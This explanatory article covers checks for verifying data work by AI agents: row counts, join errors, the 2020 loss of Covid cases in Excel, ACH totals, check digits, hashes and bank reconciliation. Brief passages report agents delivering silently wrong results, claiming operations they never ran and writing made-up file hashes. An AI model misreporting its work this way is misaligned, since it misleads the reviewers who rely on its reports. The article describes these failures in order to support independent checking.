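To test the system, Rankothge and colleagues planted nine errors, each in its own copy of the data. The system set aside the affected values or rows in five cases and marked or logged the problem in the other four. The planted errors closely follow the list of faults the system was built to handle, so the test is good evidence that it handles known kinds of faulty row, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody anticipated. The row counts can also balance when a value is wrong. For example, if two rows have the same key, the loader keeps whichever comes first in the file, which may be the wrong one.

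### Joins that multiply or lose rows

A join combines two tables by matching rows that have the same value in a chosen column, called the key. Suppose the agent adds a contact person to each invoice by looking up the invoice's department in a contact list. The list has two people for each department, so every invoice matches twice, and the first two invoices become four rows.

| Invoice number | Amount | Department | Contact |
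|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 1,200 | Sales | Ana |
| 1041 | 1,200 | Sales | Ben |
| 1042 | 850 | Operations | Chloe |
| 1042 | 850 | Operations | Dev |

All six invoices become 12 rows totaling 20,000. The join works as designed and produces no error message. Counting the rows before and after the join would reveal the problem, as would checking that each department appears only once in the contact list.

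Joins can also lose rows. An inner join keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables. If the contact list has two people for Sales and nobody for Operations, the three Sales invoices appear twice and the three Operations invoices disappear. The result still has six rows, so the count passes. The control total is 10,860 and the hash total is 6,258, so both fail.

The final row count can also look right because a later step hides the extra rows. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) gives the example of a customer with three order lines and four shipments. Joining the two lists by customer produces 12 rows, which repeat each order line four times and each shipment three times. If the agent then totals the rows by customer, the final table has one row per customer, as the user asked, but revenue is four times the correct figure and units shipped are three times the correct figure. Counting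 the rows right after the join would catch the error.

AI agents sometimes add or lose rows when they join tables. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which the data-analysis agent DS-STAR scored zero. In 405 of them, about 70%, it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. In one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without a key, which paired every entry in one with every entry in the other and gave 25 rows instead of five. In another task, an inner join silently dropped a year of data.

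Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR that checks an agent's operations against what it has recorded about the data. If the agent tries to join two multi-row tables without a key, it must supply one or confirm that it wants every combination of rows. Over 1,054 tasks, RADAR had 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. Among delivered answers, the share with wrong transformations, which include bad joins, fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while the share that used the wrong data or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. RADAR also changes how the agent searches its files, so the improvement can't all be attributed to its checks. The pattern still makes sense, because a program can detect a suspicious join without information about what the user wanted, but can't detect a wrong selection so easily.

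When nobody knows how many rows to expect, a rough limit on how much the row count can change is still useful. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, describes a system that warns when a step removes at least 30% of the rows or adds at least 500%. In one task, three files of hourly measurements had no header line, so the agent's code read the first measurement in each as the column names. The merge that followed multiplied the number of rows by 260. The rule caught this on a sample of 100 rows.

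Limits this wide would miss the errors on the six invoices, because losing invoice 1044 removes 17% of the rows and the join with the contact list adds 100%. Khurana chose the 30% limit partly to avoid false alarms from steps that are meant to summarise data. The system also supports a more precise check, in which each step is declared in advance to keep, reduce or increase the number of rows. Adding a contact to each invoice should keep the number at six, so a result of 12 rows would fail the check.

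### The Covid-19 cases lost in England

File formats can also lose rows. In October 2020 the UK's Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament that 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests had been missing from the daily figures over eight days (*Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*). The people tested had received their results, but their cases had not reached the contact tracing system. Public Health England reported that 11,968 of the cases should have appeared in the last three days of that period (*PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases*, 2020).

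*Excel* (BBC News, 2020) traced the loss to the way Public Health England combined the laboratories' results. The laboratories sent CSV files, which are plain text lists with no limit on length, and an automatic process copied them into Excel templates in an old format. The old format holds 65,536 rows and the current one 1,048,576, according to the Guardian, quoted in FlowingData's *Excel spreadsheet limit leads to 16000 Covid-19 cases left off daily count* (2020). Each test took up several rows, so a template had room for only about 1,400 cases, and the process dropped the rest.

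Baroness Harding, who ran NHS Test and Trace, gave a different account in a letter published by UK Parliament. She denied that an old format was the cause and wrote that some Excel files had not uploaded because they exceeded their size threshold. If whole files failed to upload, a count of files would have been enough to reveal the loss. It would not have revealed missing rows at the end of files that did arrive, because the number of files would have been right.

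Comparing the number of cases in the laboratories' original CSV files with the number in the central system would have revealed the loss in either situation. A count from the Excel templates would have left out the same cases. The check also had to count cases rather than rows, since one test could take up many rows.

Checking the published figures for anything odd was a much weaker check. England was reporting around 8,200 cases a day at the time (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*). The missing cases averaged about 2,000 a day, so the figures remained believable. The average loss over the eight days would not have reached Khurana's 30% limit either.

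Researchers disagree about how much harm the delay did. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, compared areas of England and linked the delay to more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 extra deaths. Findlater and colleagues followed the records of the people affected and their contacts. They found that tracing took three days longer on average, with some sign of extra transmission outside households but no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths. Their study tracked individual cases more closely, but it could not follow unreported contacts.

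The immediate remedy was to split the data into smaller files. This makes a file less likely to reach the limit but doesn't show when one has, so an agent that exports data to Excel needs the row count. It should also be suspicious of a result with exactly 65,536 or 1,048,576 rows, or of exactly 100 or 1,000 records from an online service, since many services return only the first page of results unless the agent asks for more.

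### A payment file with its own totals

US companies send wages and other payments to their banks in ACH files. As the first section described, each batch in an ACH file ends with a count, a money total and a hash total. Nacha's *ACH File Details* lists two money totals, one for debits and one for credits. The hash total, called the entry hash, is the sum of the receiving banks' numbers for all the payments, using only the first eight digits of each number. The control record for the whole file also gives the number of batches, so it can reveal a missing batch as well as a missing payment.

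Here is a small payroll with invented bank numbers.

| Employee | Receiving bank | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ali | 10000001 | 1,500 |
| Bea | 10000001 | 1,800 |
| Carl | 20000002 | 2,100 |

The batch's control record would show 3 entries, an entry hash of 40000004, debits of 0 and credits of 5,400. If someone later changes Bea's bank to 20000002, the hash of the entries becomes 50000005 and no longer matches the one in the control record.

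Some companies also include the matching withdrawal from their own account, and Nacha calls the result a balanced file. Debits and credits then both total 5,400, so the reviewer can check that they match. The withdrawal adds a fourth entry to the file and the company's own bank number to the hash.

The reviewer needs to know what the count covers. Moov's *Sequence of records and description* explains that the count includes addenda, which are extra records with details about a payment, but not the records that open and close a batch. If Bea's payment has one addendum, the count for the three payments is 4. The hash field has room for ten digits, and according to the Thomson Reuters help page, the software cuts off a longer sum. Anyone who recomputes the hash has to shorten it in the same way, or a large but correct file will cause a false alarm.

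An agent that builds an ACH file will normally compute the control records from the entries it has written. These records can reveal later changes, but if the agent left Carl out of the payroll, they would correctly show 2 entries and 3,300 in credits. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to compare the file's totals with the payroll register, which shows three employees and 5,400. A second copy of the file would also pass its own checks, so each file has a creation date and an identifying letter or digit to help the bank recognise a duplicate.

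The control figures also leave out the employees' account numbers. One wrong digit in Bea's account number could send 1,800 to a stranger without changing any of the totals. The bank number has some protection because its ninth digit, which the entry hash leaves out, is a check digit.

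## Check digits, checksums and file hashes

In the trials on the six invoices, the row count, control total and hash total all stayed the same when an agent gave invoices 1041 and 1042 each other's amounts. A plain sum ignores which amount belongs to which invoice. A weighted total takes this into account by multiplying each amount by its invoice number before adding. For the correct invoices, it is

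$$1041 \times 1{,}200 + 1042 \times 850 + \dots + 1046 \times 3{,}245 = 10{,}440{,}800.$$

After the swap it is 10,441,150, which is 350 higher. In general, if two rows with weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ exchange their amounts $a_i$ and $a_j$, the weighted total changes by

$$(w_i - w_j)(a_j - a_i).$$

This is zero only if the two weights or the two amounts are equal, so the weighted total detects any single swap between different invoices. Swapping the amounts of 1041 and 1043, which even the department totals didn't detect, lowers the weighted total by 2,220. In Excel, the SUMPRODUCT function calculates the total in one cell.

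Weighting each amount by its invoice number keeps the total the same when the workbook is sorted, because the number moves with the amount. Row positions could also serve as weights, but sorting would then change the total and cause a false alarm.

A weighted total can still miss combinations of errors. If invoice 1041 is 100 too high, 1042 is 200 too low and 1043 is 100 too high, both the plain and the weighted totals are right. Accidents rarely produce such a pattern. A more likely problem is an error in a column that isn't part of the sum, such as booking invoice 1046 to the wrong department, which changes neither total.

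### Check digits

Many identification numbers include a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the other digits. Software can then test the number without looking it up. The calculation should weight each digit by its position, because the order of the digits matters.

Most payment cards use a rule by the IBM engineer Hans Peter Luhn. Calculating the check digit for 7992739871 starts by doubling every second digit from right to left, beginning with the last one, and subtracting 9 from any result above 9.

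| Digit | 7 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | | 18 | | 4 | | 6 | | 16 | | 2 |
| Value to add | 7 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The values add up to 67. The check digit brings the sum to the next multiple of 10, so it is 3, and the full number is 79927398713.

A single wrong digit always breaks this rule. If the digit is in a position without doubling, the sum changes by 1 to 9, so it is no longer a multiple of 10. The same is true in doubled positions, because doubling turns the ten digits into ten different values. In the table below, $f(x)$ is the value the digit $x$ contributes in a doubled position.

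| $x$ | $f(x)$ | Last digit of $10 + f(x) - x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 |

The last column shows which swaps of neighbouring digits pass the check. Two neighbours $a$ and $b$ contribute $a + f(b)$ before the swap and $b + f(a)$ after it. The two sums have the same last digit only if $a$ and $b$ have the same entry in the last column. Only 0 and 9 do, so Luhn's rule catches every adjacent swap except those between 09 and 90.

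No other choice of $f$ would close this gap. The ten values of $f(x)$ are the digits 0 to 9 in some order, so they have the same sum as the ten values of $x$, and the differences $f(x) - x$ add up to zero. The entries in the last column must therefore have a sum that ends in 0. Ten different digits would add up to 45, so at least two digits must share an entry.

Verhoeff (1969), in *Error Detecting Decimal Codes*, got around this by replacing addition. In Verhoeff's scheme, each digit stands for one of the ten ways to rotate or flip a regular pentagon so that it fits its own outline. Rotating and then flipping usually gives a different result from flipping and then rotating, so the order of the digits matters even without weights. This alone catches two thirds of adjacent swaps. Verhoeff also reassigned the digits at each position so that one check digit catches every adjacent swap and every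 single wrong digit.

Catching an error is more useful if people make it often. Verhoeff obtained samples of wrongly recorded numbers from Dutch clearing houses. Of 12,112 cases in which both the right and the wrong number had six digits, 9,574 (79%) had one wrong digit and 1,237 (10%) had two neighbouring digits swapped. Another 99 had two digits swapped across a third, as when 123 becomes 321. Luhn's rule misses all of these because it treats digits two places apart the same way.

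Verhoeff then tested different schemes on 2,136 distinct errors that affected more than one digit. He had removed repeats because one wrong number appeared 89 times. A plain digit sum missed 1,302 of the errors, Luhn's rule missed 201 and the pentagon scheme missed 104. An agent that reads scanned documents may make a different mix of errors than clerks did in the 1960s, but a scheme that catches every single-digit error will still catch one misread digit.

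International bank account numbers (IBANs) use two check digits, chosen so that the full number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Putting two zeros after 123456 gives 12345600, which leaves a remainder of 22. The check digits are therefore 98 − 22 = 76, and 12345676 leaves a remainder of 1. A real IBAN also contains letters. Before dividing, the software moves the first four characters to the end and converts each letter to a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35.

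One wrong digit changes the number by 1 to 9 times a power of 10, and swapping neighbours $a$ and $b$ changes it by $9(a-b)$ times a power of 10. Since 97 is prime and divides none of these factors, the remainder after division by 97 always changes. The same argument covers swapping two digits that have one digit between them, where the factor is 99 instead of 9. A random number has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing, compared with 1 in 10 for Luhn's rule or Verhoeff's scheme.

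An agent that delivers a list of account numbers can run the Luhn test on every row and report the number of failures. The test also finds damage done by the spreadsheet. Excel keeps only 15 significant digits, so it changes the last digit of a 16-digit card number to 0 if the card number is stored as a number instead of text. The test catches this unless the last digit was already 0.

Check digits can't reveal that a valid number belongs to someone else. Verhoeff calls such errors "immune", because a person who accurately copies the wrong number also copies its matching check digit.

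### Cyclic redundancy checks

A check digit protects one number. For a whole file, programs often use a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, which also keeps the remainder from a division. It treats the file as a string of zeros and ones and divides it by a fixed string, using subtraction without borrowing, in which equal bits give 0 and different bits give 1.

Suppose the data are 1101 and the divisor is 1011. The program appends three zeros to the data to make 1101000, then repeatedly subtracts the divisor, lining it up with the leftmost 1 each time. This gives 0110000, 0011100, 0001010 and finally 0000001. The remainder, 001, is the CRC. If the recipient divides 1101001, the data followed by the CRC, the remainder is zero.

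A change goes unnoticed only if the pattern of changed bits is a multiple of the divisor. CRC-32, a common version, has a 33-bit divisor. A shorter string can't be a multiple of a longer one, so CRC-32 catches every error confined to 32 consecutive bits. This suits storage and transmission faults, which often damage neighbouring bits. A random change spread over a longer stretch goes unnoticed in about one in $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) cases. An Excel workbook in the usual .xlsx format already has this protection, because it is a ZIP archive that stores a CRC for each file inside it.

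A CRC does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone can alter a file and then calculate four extra bytes that restore its original CRC-32.

### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to detect deliberate changes as well as accidental ones. SHA-256, a US federal standard, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which programs usually display as 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different result. An accountant's hash total has a similar name but is an ordinary sum, so it doesn't offer this protection.

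| Method | Length | Chance that a random change goes unnoticed | Protection against deliberate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luhn or Verhoeff | 1 digit | 1 in 10 | None |
| IBAN check | 2 digits | About 1 in 97 | None |
| CRC-32 | 32 bits | About 1 in 4.3 billion | None |
| SHA-256 | 256 bits | About 1 in $10^{77}$ | Strong, if the recorded hash is out of the attacker's reach |

Confidence that a hash protects against deliberate change comes from experience, not proof. An attacker could prepare two files with the same hash, called a collision, have the reviewer approve one and then use the other. Finding a collision by trying files at random would take about $2^{128}$ attempts. Finding a match for a file that somebody else has already chosen would take about $2^{256}$.

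Researchers look for shortcuts by attacking versions of SHA-256 with fewer than its 64 steps. According to *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), attacks had not gone beyond 31 steps for more than a decade. The 31-step attack long remained theoretical, until *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* produced two different inputs with the same hash in 1.2 hours.

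Progress was faster in 2026. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made collisions practical at 35 steps. A follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), cut the work for 36 steps to about $2^{58}$ operations, which is within reach. An attack on 38 steps still takes about $2^{104}$ operations, and the method fails for SHA-256 at 39. Collisions for the full 64 steps remain well out of reach.

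On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or explicitly rule out SHA-256. But they said the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards, and NIST (2026), which issues those standards, remains confident in their security. One of them builds digital signatures from hash functions, including SHA-256, so a serious weakness in SHA-256 would probably have affected it. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) also describes the recommended move to the new standards as a change to signatures and key exchange, rather than file hashes. SHA-256 still looks like a sound choice for recording which file an agent used.

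### Recording which files the agent used

Folders often contain several versions of a file, such as "prices", "prices final" and "prices final 2". In the deliverable, an agent can list the name, row count and SHA-256 hash of each input file. To check whether the agent used the latest prices, a reviewer can hash the latest file and compare the result with the listed hash. The command for hashing a file is `Get-FileHash` in Windows PowerShell and `shasum -a 256` on a Mac.

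For a quick check, comparing the first eight characters is enough. Two different files share them by accident about once in 4.3 billion cases. Someone trying to deceive the reviewer could find a match by trying a few billion files, so all 64 characters matter if deception is a concern. If the list includes the hash that begins e3b0c442, the agent hashed an empty file.

The agent should hash each file before opening it, because saving a workbook can change the date stored inside it, and therefore the hash, even if every figure stays the same. The hash of the finished workbook has to go in the accompanying message, since adding it to the workbook would change the hash.

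### Comparing two tables

File hashes are too strict for comparing tables, because the same rows in a different order or file format give a different hash. An agent can hash the contents instead:

1. Choose the columns to compare and put them in the same order in both tables.
2. Write every value in one format, for example amounts with two decimals and no thousands separator.
3. Join the values in each row with a separator that doesn't occur in the data.
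4. Sort the rows, keeping any duplicates, and hash the resulting text.

Without a separator between fields, the values 12 and 3 would look the same as 1 and 23. Removing duplicate rows would hide an invoice that the agent entered twice. Some programs avoid sorting by hashing each row and combining the hashes with XOR, the subtraction without borrowing that CRCs use, but then two identical rows cancel each other out.

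For the six invoices, the agent could hash the invoice numbers and amounts in the source, do the same for the workbook, and compare the two hashes. This would catch the missing invoice, the replaced one, the mistyped amount and the swapped amounts. It would not catch the invoice booked to the wrong department, because the source has no department column.

When two hashes differ, the reviewer can't tell from them where the data differs or by how much. Hashing each row separately shows which rows differ, because their hashes appear in only one table, but still not by how much. Hashes also can't allow for a tolerance, because a difference of one cent changes the hash as completely as a difference of a million. Hashes therefore suit data that the agent should have copied exactly, while recalculated figures need totals with a tolerance for rounding. Excel has no built-in SHA-256 function, so a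 weighted total is easier for a reviewer who has only the workbook.

### Unchanged data can still be wrong

A matching hash shows that two sets of data are the same, but not that they are correct or were the right data to use. In the canteen job, an out-of-date price file would match its recorded hash, and the costs based on it would still be wrong. The hash would reveal the problem only if the reviewer compared it with the hash of the current price file, obtained from the supplier or from someone who knows which version is current.

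A hash in the list of inputs doesn't prove that the results came from that file. The agent could hash the right file and then load another, or load only half of it. Comparing the file's row counts and control totals with those in the workbook can catch many of these errors.

Agents sometimes report operations they never ran, and a language model can write a plausible 64-character hash without calculating it. Nobody can tell a real hash from an invented one by looking at it, so a hash printed in a report is useful only if someone recomputes it from a copy of the file that the agent could not have altered.

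## Reconciling the result to a source outside it

If an agent that keeps a company's books leaves out a payment, the figures in the books can still agree with each other, because the payment is missing from all of them. The bank has its own record of the payment, so comparing the books with the bank statement reveals the omission. An outside record is unlikely to contain the same mistake, which makes this a stronger test than checking the books against themselves, even in double-entry bookkeeping, which has an unusual number of internal checks.

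### Double entry and the trial balance

The merchant Benedetto Cotrugli described double-entry bookkeeping in 1458, and the Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli published the system in 1494. Each account has debits on the left and credits on the right. *On Double-Entry Bookkeeping* (Ellerman, 2014) represents an account with debits $d$ and credits $c$ mathematically as $[d\,//\,c]$. To add two accounts, you add their debits together and their credits together. An account with equal debits and credits counts as zero.

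In Ellerman's example, a company starts with assets of 15,000, liabilities of 10,000 and equity of 5,000. It then uses up some materials, makes some goods and repays part of a loan.

| | Assets | Liabilities | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [15,000 // 0] | [0 // 10,000] | [0 // 5,000] |
| Use up materials worth 1,200 | [0 // 1,200] | | [1,200 // 0] |
| Make goods worth 1,500 | [1,500 // 0] | | [0 // 1,500] |
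| Repay 800 of the loan | [0 // 800] | [800 // 0] | |
| End | [16,500 // 2,000] | [800 // 10,000] | [1,200 // 6,500] |

The first row adds up to [15,000 // 15,000], which is zero, and each transaction also adds up to zero. So the accounts still balance at the end, with 18,500 on each side, and would balance after any number of transactions.

A trial balance tests this invariant by listing every account's balance in a debit or credit column. Here, the debit column contains assets of 14,500, and the credit column contains liabilities of 9,200 and equity of 5,300, which also total 14,500.

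Ellerman notes that computers work with positive and negative numbers instead of two-sided accounts, with the same result. If an exported ledger records debits as positive amounts and credits as negative ones, all the amounts should add up to zero. Testing each transaction separately is better, because two unbalanced transactions can cancel out in the total.

### Errors that leave the trial balance in balance

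*3.4 Verification of accounting records*, from the British exam board AQA, lists errors that a trial balance can reveal, including mistakes in addition and entries with different amounts on the two sides. Accounting software usually does the adding and rejects unequal entries, so these errors are now rare there. They can still occur when an agent builds a ledger in an ordinary spreadsheet.

AQA also lists six errors that a trial balance does not reveal. Suppose a company pays rent of 600 from its bank account. The correct entry debits the rent account and credits the bank account. The table gives an example of each error and what a comparison with the bank statement would add. Two of the examples are adapted from aCOWtancy's *Nature of accounting errors*.

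| Error | What the agent does | Does the bank statement reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Enters nothing | Yes, it lists a payment that is not in the books |
| Wrong original figure | Enters 660 on both sides | Yes, the payment was 600 |
| Reversed entry | Debits the bank and credits rent | Yes, the books have a receipt instead of a payment |
| Wrong account | Debits repairs instead of rent | No |
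| Wrong principle | Debits equipment, which is an asset, instead of rent, which is an expense | No |
| Offsetting errors | Makes the totals for rent and sales each 100 too high | No |

The agent added 600 instead of subtracting it, so the bank balance in the books is 1,200 too high. When two balances differ, it is worth looking for an entry of half the difference.

Booking rent as repairs leaves profit unchanged, since both are expenses, but booking it as equipment makes profit 600 too high, at least until the company starts writing the equipment off. The bank statement can't reveal either mistake because it shows how much left the account but not what the payment was for. The landlord's invoice would show that it was for rent.

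### A bank reconciliation

At the end of a month, the company's books have a bank balance of 12,600, but the bank statement has 13,150. Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Effective Bank Reconciliations* (2024) breaks the comparison into ten steps, including an early check that the opening balances match. A shorter procedure works for any two records:

1. Choose an outside record that covers the same accounts and period.
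2. Match the items in the two records one by one.
3. List the items left over on each side.
4. Explain each leftover item with evidence.
5. Calculate how much of the difference is still unexplained, and show the amount even if it is zero.

In this example, four items have no match.

| Item | Appears in | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque 211 | Books only | 350 | Cleared on the 3rd of the next month |
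| Cheque 214 | Books only | 550 | Cleared on the 5th of the next month |
| Deposit | Books only | 300 | Reached the account on the 1st of the next month |
| Bank fee | Statement only | 50 | Line on the statement |

The rule is to adjust the record that lacks the item. The bank had not yet paid the two cheques or received the deposit, so these items change the bank's balance. The fee changes the balance in the books.

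| | Bank | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 13,150 | 12,600 |
| Outstanding cheques | −900 | |
| Deposit in transit | +300 | |
| Bank fee | | −50 |
| Adjusted balance | 12,550 | 12,550 |
| **Unexplained difference** | **0** | |

Only the fee needs a new entry in the books. The Georgia guide also tells readers to adjust their cash book for outstanding transactions. The books already include the cheques and the deposit, so an agent that followed this literally would count them twice and lower the balance to 11,950. The worksheet in Rahman and Simpson's *Bank Reconciliation* correctly applies both to the bank's side.

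The original difference of 550 happens to equal the amount of cheque 214. An agent that searched for one item of the right size would find the cheque and miss the other three items, which cancel out (350 − 300 − 50 = 0), so the fee would be left out of the books. A plug of 550 would also make the balances match, with no real cheque behind it. Matching every item takes longer, but a program can do most of it.

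For a cheque or deposit, the next bank statement is the best evidence. A cheque that stays on the list for months needs a better explanation than "outstanding", because it may never have been sent.

Sometimes the evidence isn't available. *OfficeTown* (2026) includes a test case for AI agents in which a company's card payments are off by $42.50, and the files lack the settlement records and fee details needed to investigate. The agent has to name the missing evidence and leave the difference unresolved. A $42.50 card fee might well be the cause, but the agent would be guessing if it booked one.

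It is safer for an agent to write a program that matches the items than to match them by reading. Gould argues in *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problems?* that work with definite rules belongs in ordinary software, because a language model that is 99.9% accurate still gets 10 of 10,000 records wrong. Gould works for Circit, a company in the audit business, but test results also support this argument.

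*DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify which entry in an invented ledger fails to reconcile, if any. The ledgers come in groups with small differences between them, and a model passes a group only if it answers correctly for every ledger in it. Perplexity Decider, which answers without reasoning first, passed 41.3% of the groups. The general model GLM-5.3 passed 69.7% at its lowest reasoning setting. The research team's own model, which reasons when it is unsure, passed 87.6%.

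### Choosing the outside record

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. According to its standard *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Evidence that auditors obtain themselves is also more reliable than evidence they receive indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than converted copies. Collecting more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

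By these standards, one bank statement is stronger evidence than twenty extra totals from the agent's workbook, and it is strongest if the reviewer downloads it from the bank. If the agent converts the statement to a spreadsheet and compares that spreadsheet with the books, a misread line can affect both sides of the comparison. Similarly, the PCAOB says that when a company gives its auditor electronic records it received from outside, the auditor should find out how the company handled them and test either the records for changes or the company's controls over them.

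Two reports can look independent when they aren't. If a sales dashboard and a monthly report draw on the same database, an order missing from the database will be missing from both. It would be better to compare either one with the payments customers made.

### Roll-forwards

A roll-forward checks a balance against its history:

$$\text{opening balance} + \text{additions} - \text{reductions} = \text{closing balance}.$$

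If a warehouse starts the month with 400 boxes, receives 250 and ships 310, it should end with 340. If somebody counts the boxes and finds 332, 8 are unaccounted for. They may be broken or stolen, or the agent may have missed a shipment.

The roll-forward is a check only if the closing balance comes from a count. If the workbook calculates that balance as 400 + 250 − 310, the figures agree whatever happened in the warehouse. The opening balance should also equal the previous month's closing balance. If March closed at 400 and April opens at 420, somebody has changed an old figure or started from the wrong file, and April's roll-forward alone would not reveal it.

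An agent can also use a roll-forward to test whether it has read a document correctly. Suppose the bank statement opens at 11,900, with deposits of 6,000 and withdrawals of 4,750, so it should close at 13,150. If the agent misreads a withdrawal of 480 as 840, it will calculate a closing balance of 12,790, which is 360 too low. Sometimes the document itself is wrong. The accounting test *FinBalance* (2026) includes bank statements whose closing balance conflicts with their own transactions.

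### Bridges between two versions of a dataset

When a user sends a corrected file, the results change and the reviewer will want to know why. A bridge explains the change by matching the rows of the old and new files on an identifier such as the invoice number. Here is an example for a list of sales.

| | Rows | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Old file | 200 | 84,000 |
| Rows only in the old file | −4 | −2,900 |
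| Rows only in the new file | +7 | +3,100 |
| Rows with a higher amount in the new file (3 rows) | | +1,900 |
| Rows with a lower amount in the new file (2 rows) | | −1,500 |
| New file | 203 | 84,600 |

The agent has to calculate each line of the bridge from the rows themselves, not by subtraction, as with the excluded rows in a filter. The identifiers must also be unique and stable. If an old invoice has a new number in the new file, the bridge will contain one removed row and one added row for the same sale.

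Even a correct bridge shows only where the files differ. The reason four sales disappeared has to come from the user or from a document such as a credit note.

A bridge can also reconcile counts in a report. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a Nepali tourist town with 100 AI agents as its residents. They started 98 runs and analysed 91. Of the other seven, six failed because one of the language models kept producing duplicate identifiers, and the researchers excluded one because it had 56 tourist arrivals, below the minimum of 56.5 set in advance.

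Readers can confirm the count of 91 runs from other figures in the paper. Its list of experiments comes to 86 runs of 336 simulated hours after the exclusions, four of 2,016 hours and one of 4,368 hours. These add up to 91 runs and 41,328 hours, and the paper gives both totals elsewhere.

### How much detail to compare

Regmi and colleagues checked each resident separately, rather than comparing only the town's total money with the total of all transactions. The change in a resident's cash and bank balance had to equal exactly the sum of that resident's transactions.

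Suppose tourists pay Asha 400, Bina 100 and Chandra 500, and Bina pays Asha 300, but the export is missing Bina's payment to Asha.

| Resident | Change in balance | Sum of exported transactions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 700 | 400 | 300 |
| Bina | −200 | 100 | −300 |
| Chandra | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The totals agree because a payment between two residents doesn't change the town's total money, so they would still agree if the export lost a thousand such payments. According to Regmi and colleagues, checking each resident catches truncated exports and bookkeeping bugs that a check on totals would miss.

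That check and 16 others passed in all 91 runs. Another compared two counts of tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, and passed in 73. It failed in all 18 runs with one model because only one of the counts included the model's malformed responses. The last check compared a measure of inequality with a snapshot and passed in only 28 runs, because the snapshot could be slightly out of date if another run had used the same simulated world in the meantime. Regmi and colleagues published both results with their causes, which is more informative than loosening the checks until they passed.

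However, the transactions and balances both come from the same simulation software. The team wrote a second program in another programming language to compare them, which would probably reveal a bug in the first program's arithmetic. But the comparison would still pass if the software recorded the same wrong amount in both places, and the simulated town has no outside bank whose records could be checked.

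British rules specify how much detail payment firms must compare when they reconcile. The Financial Conduct Authority, their regulator, requires them to keep customers' money safe and to reconcile it at least once every reconciliation day. Under the rules in FCA (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2026, a firm compares its records with the bank's for each account and each currency. It also compares the money it holds with what it owes its customers, and ignores negative balances when adding up what it owes. If three customers have balances of 500, 300 and −200, the firm must hold 800. If it held only the net total of 600, it would be using the first two customers' money to cover the third one's debt.

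The rules also distinguish between differences that need investigation and those caused only by timing, such as when a payment reaches the two systems at different times. When a firm can't resolve a difference with the bank at once, it must assume that the record requiring more money is right and make up the shortfall itself. An agent can't add money to an account, but it can tell the reviewer which of two conflicting figures would do more harm if it were wrong.

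A more detailed comparison takes more work, and it can't be more detailed than the outside record. If a supplier reports only monthly totals, the agent can check the total for each month but not the individual invoices. It makes sense to reconcile at least to the level of detail the reader will use. If managers decide budgets by department, the agent should reconcile each department's figures.

### Tolerances and differences that cancel out

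In a reconciliation, the tolerance should apply to the unexplained difference, not the original one. The initial difference of 550 between the bank and the books was no cause for concern, but an unexplained 5 at the end would be, because both records are exact to the cent. Rounding can justify a small tolerance, but if the two sides use different exchange rates, the agent should calculate the effect and list it as a reconciling item instead of widening the tolerance.

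A small unexplained difference can still matter. Some accountants treat errors below 5% as unimportant, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this only as a first step. A small error can turn a loss into a profit or put a company in breach of a loan agreement. It may matter less in an estimate than in a figure that can be measured precisely. An agent usually doesn't know about the loan agreement, so it should report the amount and let the reader judge.

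The bulletin also warns against netting errors. If a company overstates both its revenue and its expenses by the same large amount, its profit is right but its accounts are still misleading. For differences $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the net and gross differences are

$$N = \left|\sum_i e_i\right| \quad\text{and}\quad G = \sum_i |e_i|.$$

The net difference $N$ can be zero no matter how large the gross difference $G$ is. In the bridge between the two sales files, the total rose by 600, but the gross difference was 9,400. Showing both figures takes one extra cell.

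Zhuang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the order of the answer options for the model Kev 27B. Its accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points, although 4.9% of its answers changed. About 2.0% went from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right, so the rest must have gone from one wrong answer to another. Someone who compared only the two accuracy scores would miss most of these changes.

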